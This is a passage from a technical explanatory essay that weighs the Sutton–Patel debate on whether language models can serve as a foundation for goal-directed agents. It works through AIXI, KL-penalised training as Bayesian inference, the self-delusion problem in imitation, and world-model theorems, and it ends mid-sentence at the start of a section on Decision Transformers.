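# Are language-model research and research on goal-directed agents connected?

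## The claim that language models and goal-directed agents are separate problems

A language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next, given the words so far. In AI research, an agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that change it, over many steps, toward a goal. Examples include a chess program and a program that books a flight by clicking through an airline's website. Many agents now on sale are language-model agents, in which a language model chooses the actions and a surrounding program, called the harness, gives it observations, keeps its notes and carries out the actions.

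Researchers disagree about whether this combination has a future. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, received the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. He argues that language models mimic people and are the wrong starting point for building a machine that figures out what to do. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, challenged him in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), arguing the view common among people who build language models that these models are the base on which agents will learn from experience.

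### How each kind of system learns

In the first stage of training a language model, called pretraining, developers cut a very large body of existing text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. For the sentence "She put the kettle on the stove", the model receives everything up to the last word and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.4 to "stove", 0.2 to "table" and almost 0 to "Tuesday". The correct token is "stove", so the penalty, called the loss, is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make "stove" somewhat more likely in that position. If its probability rose to 0.5, the loss would fall to 0.69. Repeating this over trillions of tokens lowers the average of −ln p(next token | all tokens before it), which is the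 only quantity the procedure is designed to lower. A language model is one kind of generative model, a model trained to reproduce the distribution of its data. Other generative models do the same for images or video.

Reinforcement learning can start without any text. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed, so that actions that lead to more reward become more likely. It repeats this process for as long as it runs.

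Rewards often come late, which makes learning difficult. A chess player may get no reward until the game ends. Sutton's best-known answer is temporal difference learning, which adds a value function, an estimate of the rewards still to come. Suppose an agent estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, captures a bishop, and then raises the estimate to 0.62. The rise of 0.12 reinforces the capture immediately, even if the game lasts another forty moves. The learning signal after each step is r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward just received, V(s) and V(s′) are the estimates before and after the step, and γ is a number no larger than 1 that discounts later rewards.

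Sutton's standard agent has two further parts. One turns raw sensation into a sense of where the agent is now. The other is a world model, which predicts what will happen in the environment, including the results of an action. The agent learns this model from everything it observes, and reward is only a small part of that. Sutton wants to use the word "model" only for this component. In a July 2026 talk in Shanghai, reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026), he said such a model should predict, for example, whether you will be happy if you take a particular job.

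A language model is pretrained on text that people wrote before training began, whereas an agent produces its own data by acting. Success in pretraining is measured by the probability the model gave to the word a person wrote, and in reinforcement learning by the total reward. A bad guess in pretraining also doesn't change the rest of the text, while a chess agent that loses its queen has to play on without it.

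That last contrast holds only during pretraining. During use, each token a language model produces becomes part of its next input, and if a harness runs the commands it writes, its output also changes files and websites. It helps to distinguish Sutton's objections about training from those about use.

### Sutton's argument and Patel's replies

Sutton adopted the view of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. On this view, a system without goals behaves but is not intelligent. Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token. Sutton did not count this as a goal, because the model's predictions don't affect the tokens it receives. Patel agreed that it was not a goal about the external world.

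This seems right as a description of pretraining. But it only covers how the word "goal" applies to a system that just predicts, and leaves open what the same system will do once someone gives it a task and a computer to use.

Sutton infers that because language models lack a goal, they also lack a standard for judging what they say. In reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward, so one can check advice by trying it. When a language model produces a sentence in a conversation, nothing in its set-up determines whether it was the right one. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, he made a related argument in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but cannot evaluate its own outputs, and so cannot make real discoveries.

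Patel thought there was an obvious check, since the model predicts a token and the text then supplies the true one. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model ought to say, which makes it an action, whereas a world model would have to predict how the world responds. Patel pointed out that a language model can be asked how a user is likely to reply, and will answer. Sutton agreed, but denied that the answer was a prediction "in the substantive sense", because nothing in the model changes when the user replies differently. Patel then gave the example of a model that drops a failing approach halfway through a mathematics problem and tries another, but this did not change Sutton's mind.

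One complaint is that a surprising reply doesn't lastingly change a language model. This is generally true of the models companies run, because training has stopped and their weights are fixed, but a chess agent with fixed weights wouldn't learn from its opponent's surprising moves either. The other complaint, that text contains only what people say, looks weaker, because people also write down what happened. A laboratory notebook records a procedure and then its result, and a computer log records a command and then the machine's response, so predicting the line that follows a procedure or command means predicting a consequence. How well a model learns about consequences from other people's records has to be measured, because Sutton's definitions don't settle it.

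Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, meaning a reasonable set of first attempts, which training by experience can then improve. Sutton disagreed, arguing that prior knowledge is an initial belief about what is true, so a model can't have it where there is no right thing to say.

Patel's side cares so much about priors because an agent without one may never find a reward to learn from. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, each with ten options, and gives a reward only if all twenty choices are correct. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so in practice it never sees a reward. An agent whose first guesses are right nine times in ten succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about one attempt in eight. These numbers are invented, real tasks are rarely so strict, and value functions exist partly to reduce this problem.

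Sutton's objection also seems to rule out too much. A prior can be formed before there is a standard of success for judging it. If a developer pretrains a model on Monday and gives it a rewarded task on Tuesday, Tuesday's reward provides the truth for judging Monday's guesses. Sutton himself hopes that one digital agent could learn about the world and that others could then start from a copy of it, which he thinks would matter much more than learning from people. His preference about where starting knowledge comes from is not an argument that there can be no such knowledge.

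#### The concession about mathematics

Patel's best example was a language model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after pretraining and then reinforcement learning. He suggested that this model had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton partly agreed, but said mathematics is different because working out the consequences of assumptions resembles ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. In mathematics, he said, the models can have the goal of finding a proof, and "they are in some way given that goal".

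The agents Sutton prefers also have given goals, which are supplied by a person, a prompt or a reward designer, as opposed to self-set goals, which the system chooses for itself. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary, and that it could be winning for a chess player or getting nuts for a squirrel. A chess agent's goal comes from whoever wrote its reward. If a given goal is enough to make a chess program goal-directed, it is hard to see why it would not be enough for a language model that searches for proofs. Sutton would also add a reward for understanding the environment better, which moves some way toward self-set goals, though a designer still has to decide to include that reward.

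After the concession, the remaining boundary is between mathematics and the empirical world. It is unclear on which side Sutton would put programming, because running a program is computation, but programmers spend much of their time finding out how unfamiliar software behaves.

#### The bitter lesson

Sutton's last argument is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he claimed that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have outperformed methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Building in expert knowledge helps within the span of one project, but far more computation becomes available soon afterwards, and the general methods then do better. One of his examples is computer chess, where the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the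 dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.

Language models use enormous amounts of computation, and many people have cited the essay as a reason to make them bigger. But Sutton told Patel that they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, limited by the supply of text on the Internet. He expects systems that get their data from experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

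Patel asked why one could not simply begin with a language model and then devote the computation to learning from experience. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge does not have to be bad, but in practice it always has been. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. Later he called the bitter lesson an empirical observation about one seventy-year period, which need not hold for the next seventy.

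Sutton and Patel can both cite the game of Go in support of their views. DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on records of human games, then built AlphaZero, which learned from scratch by playing itself and became the better player. Sutton attributes the improvement to leaving out human knowledge. Patel returned to the example in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), noting that AlphaGo was already superhuman. Human data hadn't prevented that, he argued, but simply stopped helping much at sufficient scale. He borrowed AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pretraining data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

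The Go case has another limit that neither of them discussed at length. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner, so an agent can easily play millions of games. Someone who wants an agent to run a company's accounts has no perfect simulator and no equally clear way to judge success.

#### Infants, squirrels and learning on the job

Sutton and Patel disagree partly about which creature to copy. Sutton sees infants waving their arms and moving their eyes with no example to follow, and he thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He considers language a thin layer on top. Patel wants to explain what lets people make semiconductors. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out from scratch how to hunt and safely eat a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to imitate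 its elders first. Sutton accepted this account but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. The two agree on most of the facts but weigh them differently because they want to explain different abilities.

Sutton's argument is stronger on continual learning, which is learning that continues during use instead of stopping when training ends. His "big world hypothesis" is that the world is too large for any training programme to cover in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what a particular client likes and how the office works. A language model has to fit such details into its context window, the text it can process at once, whereas Sutton's agents would store them in their weights. Patel concedes that this gap is real. He suspects that some method of letting a model retrain itself as it works might close it, but he calls himself agnostic and says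 researchers have told him that the most naive version does not work well.

This gap doesn't separate the two fields, however, because a language model that kept learning would no longer have it. Sutton also complained in the interview that training a network on something new often erases what it learned before. He was describing deep learning in general, and the problem applies equally to reinforcement-learning agents that use the same kind of network.

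By August 2026, Rich Sutton was publicly putting language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast episode with Sutton and his former student. The introduction to a Chinese translation of the same conversation, 网易's *强化学习之父：“我没疯，是整个AI圈疯了* (2026), describes him as calling them an amazing scientific breakthrough while insisting that fluent language is only one part of intelligence. His figure is an impression, not a measurement, but it is hard to square with the idea that language models have nothing to offer. It gives little indication of whether the quarter we have would help anyone build the rest. His own plan for the rest is a design called OaK. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes it as a design in which every component learns continually.

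### Three claims and how to test them

The sentence "language models have nothing to do with building agents" can mean at least three things. It can mean that a model trained only to predict data has no goals of its own, that advances in language models do not help to build goal-directed agents, or that developers will build the most capable agents without starting from language models.

Patel's follow-up essay shows how easily someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. He describes a pretrained model as pure imitation, which comes close to accepting the claim about goals. He then says that reinforcement learning turns it into a coherent agent with goals, which denies the claim about usefulness. He ends by predicting that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the successors they build will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision, which is a version of the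 claim about the starting point. These positions are consistent. Someone could also hold that a model picks up purposes by imitating purposeful writers, and still think it a poor foundation because those purposes would be a jumble. The only real dependence between the claims is that if language models gave no help at all, nobody would have much reason to begin with one.

In his own statements, Sutton most clearly endorses the claims about goals and the starting point. His position on usefulness is less clear. He told Patel that language models start in exactly the wrong place, but also said that starting from human knowledge is not necessarily bad.

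Testing the claim about goals requires a model that has only been pretrained. If such a model steered toward the same outcome across many different prompts, and found new routes when someone blocked the old ones, that would be evidence against the claim. The claim would gain support if the model's apparent aims changed with whatever text it was continuing. The chat models most people use are poor evidence because developers have trained them further and the user's request gives them a goal.

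The natural way to test usefulness is to compare two agents with the same network, reward and amount of experience, one starting from a language model's weights and the other from random weights. The experiment would measure which learns faster and which performs better in the end. A large difference would count against the claim, and no difference would support it. But the pretrained agent would also have had more computation, so a careful experiment would include a third agent pretrained on something other than language. Patel asserted that no one could have trained a model to Olympiad gold from scratch, which is plausible, but his essay contains no such comparison.

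People who train these models say similar things. In September 2026 Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, brought together three of them, including Beren Millidge of Zyphra. As 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge said that training on large amounts of synthetic reasoning text already takes a model about 80 percent of the way to its final state, and that reinforcement learning then refines the policy instead of acquiring behaviour from zero. This is informed testimony against the claim about usefulness, though the figure is a remark in conversation. Millidge also partly supports Sutton's side. For AI to drive its own improvement, he said, it must propose goals, pursue them, judge the results and propose new ones for a long time without going off course, and he suspects that this may be the hardest thing to reproduce. That difficulty concerns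 goals an agent sets for itself, and an agent can be very good at pursuing goals it is given without being able to sustain this cycle.

The claim about the starting point is a forecast, so current evidence cannot settle it. It would gain support if an agent that began from nothing matched language-model agents on open-ended work with similar resources, or if the advantage of a pretrained start kept shrinking as experience grew, as it did in Go. If that advantage held up even where experience is plentiful and easy to get, the claim would be weaker. According to 胡, Sutton said in the Shanghai talk that OaK could not yet be built in full and that human-level AI might take five, ten or even twenty years, so he is not predicting that the current leaders will be overtaken soon.

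Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims, each with different weaknesses. Formal proofs can establish what follows from a definition of prediction or of a goal, but they apply to a real system only where their assumptions hold. Controlled experiments come closest to showing cause, though they usually use smaller models and simpler worlds than the ones people argue about. Behavioural tests record what a system does, but often leave unclear whether pretraining, later training or the prompt produced it. Benchmark records cover years of progress, during which the models, harnesses and training methods all changed together. Deployed systems do real work, but much of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies that sell them. The history of the two research communities can show who borrowed from whom, which is evidence that their people and ideas are connected, but only indirect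 evidence of whether one technology needs the other.

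## Theory: how predicting relates to acting

### From an ideal predictor to an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in 2000. It extends a predictor, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, so that it can also choose actions. The predictor considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. A 10-bit program, for example, has four times the weight of a 12-bit one. These weights determine the probability of whatever comes next.

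Hutter made two additions. Each observation o now comes with a reward r, and the system searches through its possible actions a for the ones with the highest expected total reward. At step k, with plans that reach to step m, AIXI chooses

aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q that outputs exactly the observations and rewards o₁r₁ … oₘrₘ when a universal computer runs it with the actions a₁ … aₘ as input. This sum gives the weight of one possible future, and the square brackets hold the total reward in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work back from the last step to the present. At each step, the sum averages the total reward over what the world might return, and the maximum picks the action with the highest average.

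Suppose only the 10-bit and the 12-bit program still fit the data, so that their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent has one move left. If the 10-bit program is right, the left button gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives nothing. If the 12-bit program is right, the left button gives nothing and the right button gives a reward of 6. The average reward is 0.8 for the left button and 1.2 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button, even though it will probably get nothing. The predictor supplies the two probabilities, but the choice of button also depends on the rewards.

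This supports the claim about goals, at least for an ideal predictor, because the goal comes from the reward, which is set outside the predictor. But it counts against the claim about usefulness, because the choice of button depends heavily on the predictor's probabilities, and better probabilities would generally lead to better choices.

No computer can run AIXI, because no procedure can weigh every possible program. Searching all possible plans is also infeasible, since every extra step multiplies their number. Hutter also assumes that some program describes the world and that the agent is not part of that world. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of universal computer lead AIXI to predict disaster from anything new, so it never explores. Incoming data will correct a mere predictor that starts with odd weights, but an agent that never explores doesn't get the data that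 would correct it.

AIXI's predictor also differs from a language model in that it takes actions as inputs and predicts only how the world responds. A language model trained on records of people at work predicts their actions too, so it can produce behaviour without any search, by sampling what a person would probably do next.

### The pretrained model as a prior

When developers train a language model on rewards, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analysed what this objective asks for. Let p₀(x) be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a text x, and let r(x) be the reward for writing it. Training looks for the distribution p that maximises

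(average of r(x) under p) − β · KL(p, p₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln(p(x)/p₀(x)) over texts drawn from p. It is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as p puts more probability on texts to which the pretrained model gave little. The number β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from the pretrained model.

The best p is p(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model can give three answers to a question, only the third earns a reward, and β is 0.2.

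| Answer | p₀ | Reward | exp(r/β) | p₀ · exp(r/β) | New p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Second | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Third | 0.01 | 1 | 148.4 | 1.484 | 0.60 |

The products add up to 2.474, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The probability of the rewarded answer rises from 1 percent to 60 percent. The first answer stays ten times as likely as the second because neither is rewarded. This distribution scores about 0.18 on the objective, which is a reward of 0.60 minus a penalty of 0.42. The unchanged model scores 0.01. Always giving the third answer earns the full reward of 1 but scores only 0.08, since the penalty is 0.2 × ln 100, or 0.92.

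To prove that the formula gives the best distribution, we can call that distribution p* and rearrange the formula to get r(x) = β · [ln p*(x) − ln p₀(x) + ln Z]. Substituting this into the objective cancels the p₀ terms and leaves β ln Z − β · KL(p, p*). The first term is constant, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so p* maximizes the objective.

Bayes' rule has the same form, in which a new probability is proportional to a prior probability times the likelihood of some evidence. Here the evidence is that the text is good, and exp(r/β) is its likelihood. Korbak and colleagues require rewards of zero or below, because a likelihood cannot exceed 1. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the example meets this condition and makes the likelihoods 0.0067, 0.0067 and 1. Multiplying these by the old probabilities and dividing by the total gives 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60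 again. The pretrained model is therefore a Bayesian prior in this kind of training.

Sutton denied that a pretrained language model could be a prior because he found no standard for a good text. His objection fails here because the reward supplies that standard. A developer creates the standard by choosing a reward, perhaps long after pretraining, whereas a prior about a coin concerns a fact that held before anyone tossed it. Sutton could still point to this difference, but it doesn't change the arithmetic.

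The proof does not show that the prior is good. If the pretrained model had given the third answer a probability of one in a million, the same training objective would have raised it only to about 0.00015. If the model had given it exactly zero, no reward could have raised it. Sutton's worry that human text is a narrow base would then be a worry about p₀, and testing it would require measuring how often good actions start with a negligible probability. As β shrinks toward zero, however, the optimum shifts all its probability to the best text, and the pretrained probabilities stop mattering as long as they aren't zero. Without a penalty, pretraining affects only whether training finds the best text and how soon, which matches Patel's reading of the Go programs.

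#### Is this still reinforcement learning?

Korbak and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for training language models, because pure reward maximisation would put all the probability on the single best text. They call this distribution collapse and cite studies of translation, summarisation and code generation in which the output became repetitive or less fluent. Methods that move a model toward a target distribution without maximising reward avoid this problem. They therefore attribute the success of penalised training to the target distribution, a conclusion that fits neither side of the dispute well.

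This argument applies well to a chatbot, which should be able to write more than one poem, but less well to an agent with a specific task. Someone who wants the cheapest flight to Lisbon doesn't need varied bookings, and the paper concedes in a footnote that for some tasks only the best output might matter.

Their proof also treats a whole text as one choice, whereas an agent acts, sees what happens and acts again. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the same equivalence for a sequence of states. But a sequence depends on chance as well as the agent's choices. Suppose an agent buys a lottery ticket half the time and one ticket in a hundred wins. The formula would raise the share of tickets that win, which no policy can do because the agent doesn't control the draw. When the world is random, one has to adjust the formula so that it changes only the probabilities of the agent's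 actions.

Developers often follow the objective only loosely. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties tend to make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The penalties can produce more measured reward for the same distance, but no more of what the developers wanted. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account does not explain why average reward in experiments rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

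One can also approach the same target without training by drawing many texts from the pretrained model and discarding the bad ones. This would take about a hundred draws for each rewarded answer in the example, or about a million if the starting probability were one in a million.

### When a predictor treats its own choice as evidence

Sampling what an expert would do next seems to take less computation than AIXI's search, but it can fail as a replacement when the expert knew something that the record leaves out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues showed this failure in *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored.

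Their smallest case has two boxes, one with a prize in it and one with a frog. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. A model then learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, without seeing what the expert knew. Half the records read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize", so none contains a frog.

This model is a perfect predictor. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 beforehand, and once the expert has opened one, it correctly predicts a prize with certainty. If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks at random, because its own prediction is 50–50. If it picks box 1, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, because everyone who opened box 1 in its records found one. The true probability is 0.5, and the model would have made the same error with box 2. The expert's choice contained information about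 where the prize was, and the model's calculation wrongly treats its own random choice as if it did too.

The remedy comes from the mathematics of causation. To condition on an action is to ask what one learns from seeing it. To treat it as an intervention, written do(action), is to ask what follows when something sets the action without regard to the hidden facts. The two calculations differ by one factor:

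P(location | action, result) ∝ P(location) · P(action | location) · P(result | location, action)

P(location | do(action), result) ∝ P(location) · P(result | location, action)

The second line leaves out the probability that an expert would have taken this action given the prize's location. Before opening the box, the model then correctly assigns a probability of 0.5 to the prize being inside. After it opens the box and finds a frog, it can infer that the prize is in the other box. A system that follows this rule learns from the effects of its actions but not from having taken them.

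In a larger example, the mistake makes a machine look better after it loses. There are five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know which machine is best starts with a probability of 0.2 for each. Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. If it counts its own choice as evidence, the probability that machine 3 is the best rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when it chooses the machine, then falls only to 0.33 after the loss. With the remedy, the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

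Ortega and colleagues published three sample runs of twenty rounds for each method. Without the remedy, two of the three imitators settled on a wrong machine, and one of them played it for the last eighteen rounds. With the remedy, all three tried several machines and ended mostly on the best one. Three runs are only an illustration, but the difference follows from how the imitator updates its beliefs after a loss. If it counts its own choice as evidence, each loss doubles the odds that the chosen machine is the best one rather than any particular other machine, whereas if it doesn't, each loss cuts those odds to a third.

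Language models are exposed to this because the tokens they generate become part of their input. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food ordering system that offers cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has only tacos, and then offers cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a share trader who profits by using private information. A model trained on the trades but not the information would predict a profit from any trade it made itself.

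#### What training on its own actions changes

Suppose the imitator opens a thousand boxes and someone records what it finds. About half the boxes will contain frogs. If developers train the model on these records, the probability it gives to a prize after opening box 1 moves toward 0.5, because its choices are now unrelated to the prize's location. This training corrects the error without anyone programming the causal rule into the model.

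Ortega and colleagues describe a version for imitation in which the expert is still available. The system acts, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training penalises the system for giving the expert's action a low probability, but the history continues from the system's own action. The system learns to predict what the world does next in the ordinary way. After enough of this training, it treats its past actions as interventions.

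The new data need to include the world's response or the expert's correction. If a model writes a lot of text and that text goes back into the training data without either, Ortega and colleagues expect retraining to confirm any errors in it.

They considered it an open problem to remove the error using only old recordings. Suppose the expert opened box 1 in a recording, and the imitator, practising on it, chooses box 2. The recording doesn't show what would have happened. Switching to another recording that begins with box 2 doesn't work, because the prize was somewhere else in that one. More recordings of the same kind don't help, because the expert's hidden knowledge affected the choice in every one.

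This supports Sutton's insistence on experience, since it identifies something that imitation can miss however large the model or dataset is. In practice, the size of the error depends on how much the observations reveal, and Ortega and colleagues expect it to be negligible when the observations contain enough information about the task and the expert's intentions. A programming agent that runs the tests after each change soon finds out whether its guess about the bug was right, whereas an agent giving medical advice by text may get no feedback for months. The repair adds interaction to a pretrained predictor, so the result doesn't support starting from random weights.

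### Agents that must contain a world model

Sutton's preferred agent includes a world model, but many agents learn only a policy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation, because an agent can sense the world directly instead of consulting a model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals has a world model, even if nobody built one into it.

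The environment in the proof has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state s and action a, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent always sees the state and can reach every state from every other. A world model is any set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on the error.

A goal is to reach certain states, or take certain actions in them, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is the depth. A goal can also allow alternatives, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and reporting the fault. The agent is a fixed rule that takes the history and the goal and returns an action. It is good enough at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. With δ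 = 0.1, if the best possible agent achieves a goal half the time, the agent must achieve it at least 45 percent of the time.

#### Reading the model off the agent's choices

Suppose an outsider wants to know the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, but can only give the agent goals and watch what it does. The outsider offers the agent a choice of two goals. For the first, the agent must take action a, and then land in s′ at most k times in its next n tries of a in state s. For the second, it must start with a different action b, and then land in s′ more than k times in n such tries of a. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing.

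The outsider repeats the offer for increasing values of k. When k is zero, "more than k" is usually the better bet, and when k is n, only "at most k" is possible. A perfect agent switches at the median number of landings. If the true probability is 0.35 and n is 20, the chance of at most 6 landings is 0.42 and the chance of at most 7 is 0.60, so the agent switches at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. The agent would also switch at 7 if the true probability were 0.34, so finer estimates need more tries. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the full table of probabilities without looking inside the agent.

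An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but the limit on its failures also limits how far off it can be. For a true probability p and goals of depth n, the error is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.17 at depth 21, 0.05 at depth 201 and 0.017 at depth 2001. Each try uses two sub-goals, so depth 201 corresponds to a hundred tries. Even a bad agent reveals something, since with δ = 0.9 the bound at depth 201 is 0.16. For a rare event with p = 0.01, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 is also about 0.01, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen at all.

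Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. For the agents with the most experience, the average error fell from 0.066 when the procedure used goals of depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 300 and beyond. The procedure worked fairly well even though the agents failed completely on some goals, which meant the theorem gave no useful guarantee. But every agent already had an explicit model and planned with it, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can recover a model and gives little evidence about whether agents that learn only a policy come to have one.

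The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only goals one step ahead. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to bring about the desired next state, but not how likely. If all actions have the same effect, for example, any choice is optimal whether the probability of success is 1 percent or 99 percent, so the agent's behaviour doesn't reveal that probability. A one-step agent therefore doesn't need a world model, though it may still have one.

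#### Random agents and hidden states

The original proof assumed that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both assumptions. The outsider now looks at which first action the agent takes more often. This works only if δ is below one half, because a less reliable agent could choose between the two goals at random every time and reveal nothing. The bound is also somewhat looser, rising from about 0.05 to 0.08 with a hundred tries, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. For agents that do not act at random, Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternative sequences.

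The result for hidden states holds even if all states look identical to the agent, so that it never knows where it is. This is because the goals still refer to the true states, and the agent can achieve them by wandering at random for as long as it takes. It only has to get the first choice right, which requires knowing which number of landings is more likely. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and everything looked the same, there would be nothing to recover. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. This leaves open how much an agent with limited time, on a real computer or in a real kitchen, must know about the parts of its surroundings it cannot see.

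#### From agent to model, and not the other way

These theorems show that a system that already achieves many goals contains a model of its environment. They don't support the claim that language models are agents, or will become agents as they improve, because a system can have an excellent model without pursuing any goals. Weather forecasting programs are an example. Turning a model into an agent still requires adding something like AIXI's reward and search.

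The theorems bear on Sutton's complaint that language models lack a world model. If a language-model agent met the conditions in some environment, it would have a model of that environment in his sense. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent was trained, so the model could have come from text, experience or both. But no one has shown that a language-model agent meets the conditions anywhere outside a toy environment. Benchmarks test a sample of tasks, and they rarely include goals such as landing in a particular state at most seven times out of twenty. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem proves only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

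The opposite direction has a plausible mechanism but no comparable theorem. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that predicting the next token can amount to different tasks depending on the text. When a story describes a situation and then what someone did, the model is trained as a policy. When the text describes an action and then its result, the model is trained to predict consequences. When the text gives two situations and then explains how one became the other, the model is trained to infer actions from their results. Zhu concludes that a general predictor may learn an implicit representation of the world in this way, and that training through interaction can strengthen it. The accuracy of that representation will vary by subject, since people write far more about cooking than about the exact force needed to open a particular jar.

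### Active inference and learning by acting

Active inference, Karl Friston's theory from neuroscience, combines prediction and action in a single model. The theory says that an organism has a generative model of its sensations. When the model and the sensations disagree, the organism can either revise the model or act to make the sensations match it. For example, someone whose body predicts a temperature of 37 degrees puts on a coat when they feel cold. The theory treats preferences as predictions, so it needs no separate reward. When the organism plans, it favours actions that should bring the sensations it prefers or reduce its uncertainty. Korbak and colleagues cite active inference as a framework in which the agent itself is a generative model.

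In *Generating meaning* (2024), Giovanni Pezzulo, Friston and colleagues see a resemblance between language models and living things, but they think the difference matters more. A living thing learns its model while acting to stay alive, so the model has to capture how its actions affect its senses and help control those effects. It also keeps testing the model by intervening in the world. Generative AI learns passively from data that others collected, so they think it lacks the basis for genuine understanding.

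The two boxes show that part of this is right, since watching someone else act can leave an observer with false expectations about acting. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients. A model trained on their notes may predict that patients who take the drug will do badly, but that wouldn't show that the drug harms them. Passive data don't always have this defect. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so someone can learn what it does from the results without ever having treated a patient. Text contains both kinds of record. It also contains many explanations of why records like the doctors' notes mislead, although a model that can repeat the explanation won't necessarily apply it when it acts.

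The argument from biology also concerns how organisms acquired their models, so it leaves open whether a model learned another way could serve an agent. A developer can pretrain a model passively and then let it act, as in the repair for the two-box error. The need to stay alive is harder to supply. On Pezzulo and Friston's account, an organism's preferences come from that need, and a language model has nothing similar. An agent that books flights can do without it because the traveller provides the preference, but a machine meant to choose its own goals would need some other source of preferences.

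## Experiments that start an agent from a generative model

A pretrained model can serve as a prior for an agent, but the mathematics doesn't determine how good a prior it is. Experimenters can test this by training two agents on the same task, only one of which has been pretrained to predict other data. In some of these experiments, pretraining on meaningless data helped as much as pretraining on an encyclopedia. In others, the agent without pretraining learned almost nothing.

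### Control as sequence prediction

*Decision Transformer* introduced an influential method in this work, initially without any pretraining. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the procedure that trains language models could replace methods such as temporal difference learning. They worked on offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Each recording lists the states, actions and rewards of an earlier agent, which may have performed badly.

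They first replaced each reward with the return-to-go, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end. If a recording has rewards of 0, 2 and 3, its returns-to-go are 5, 5 and 3. The recording then becomes a sequence

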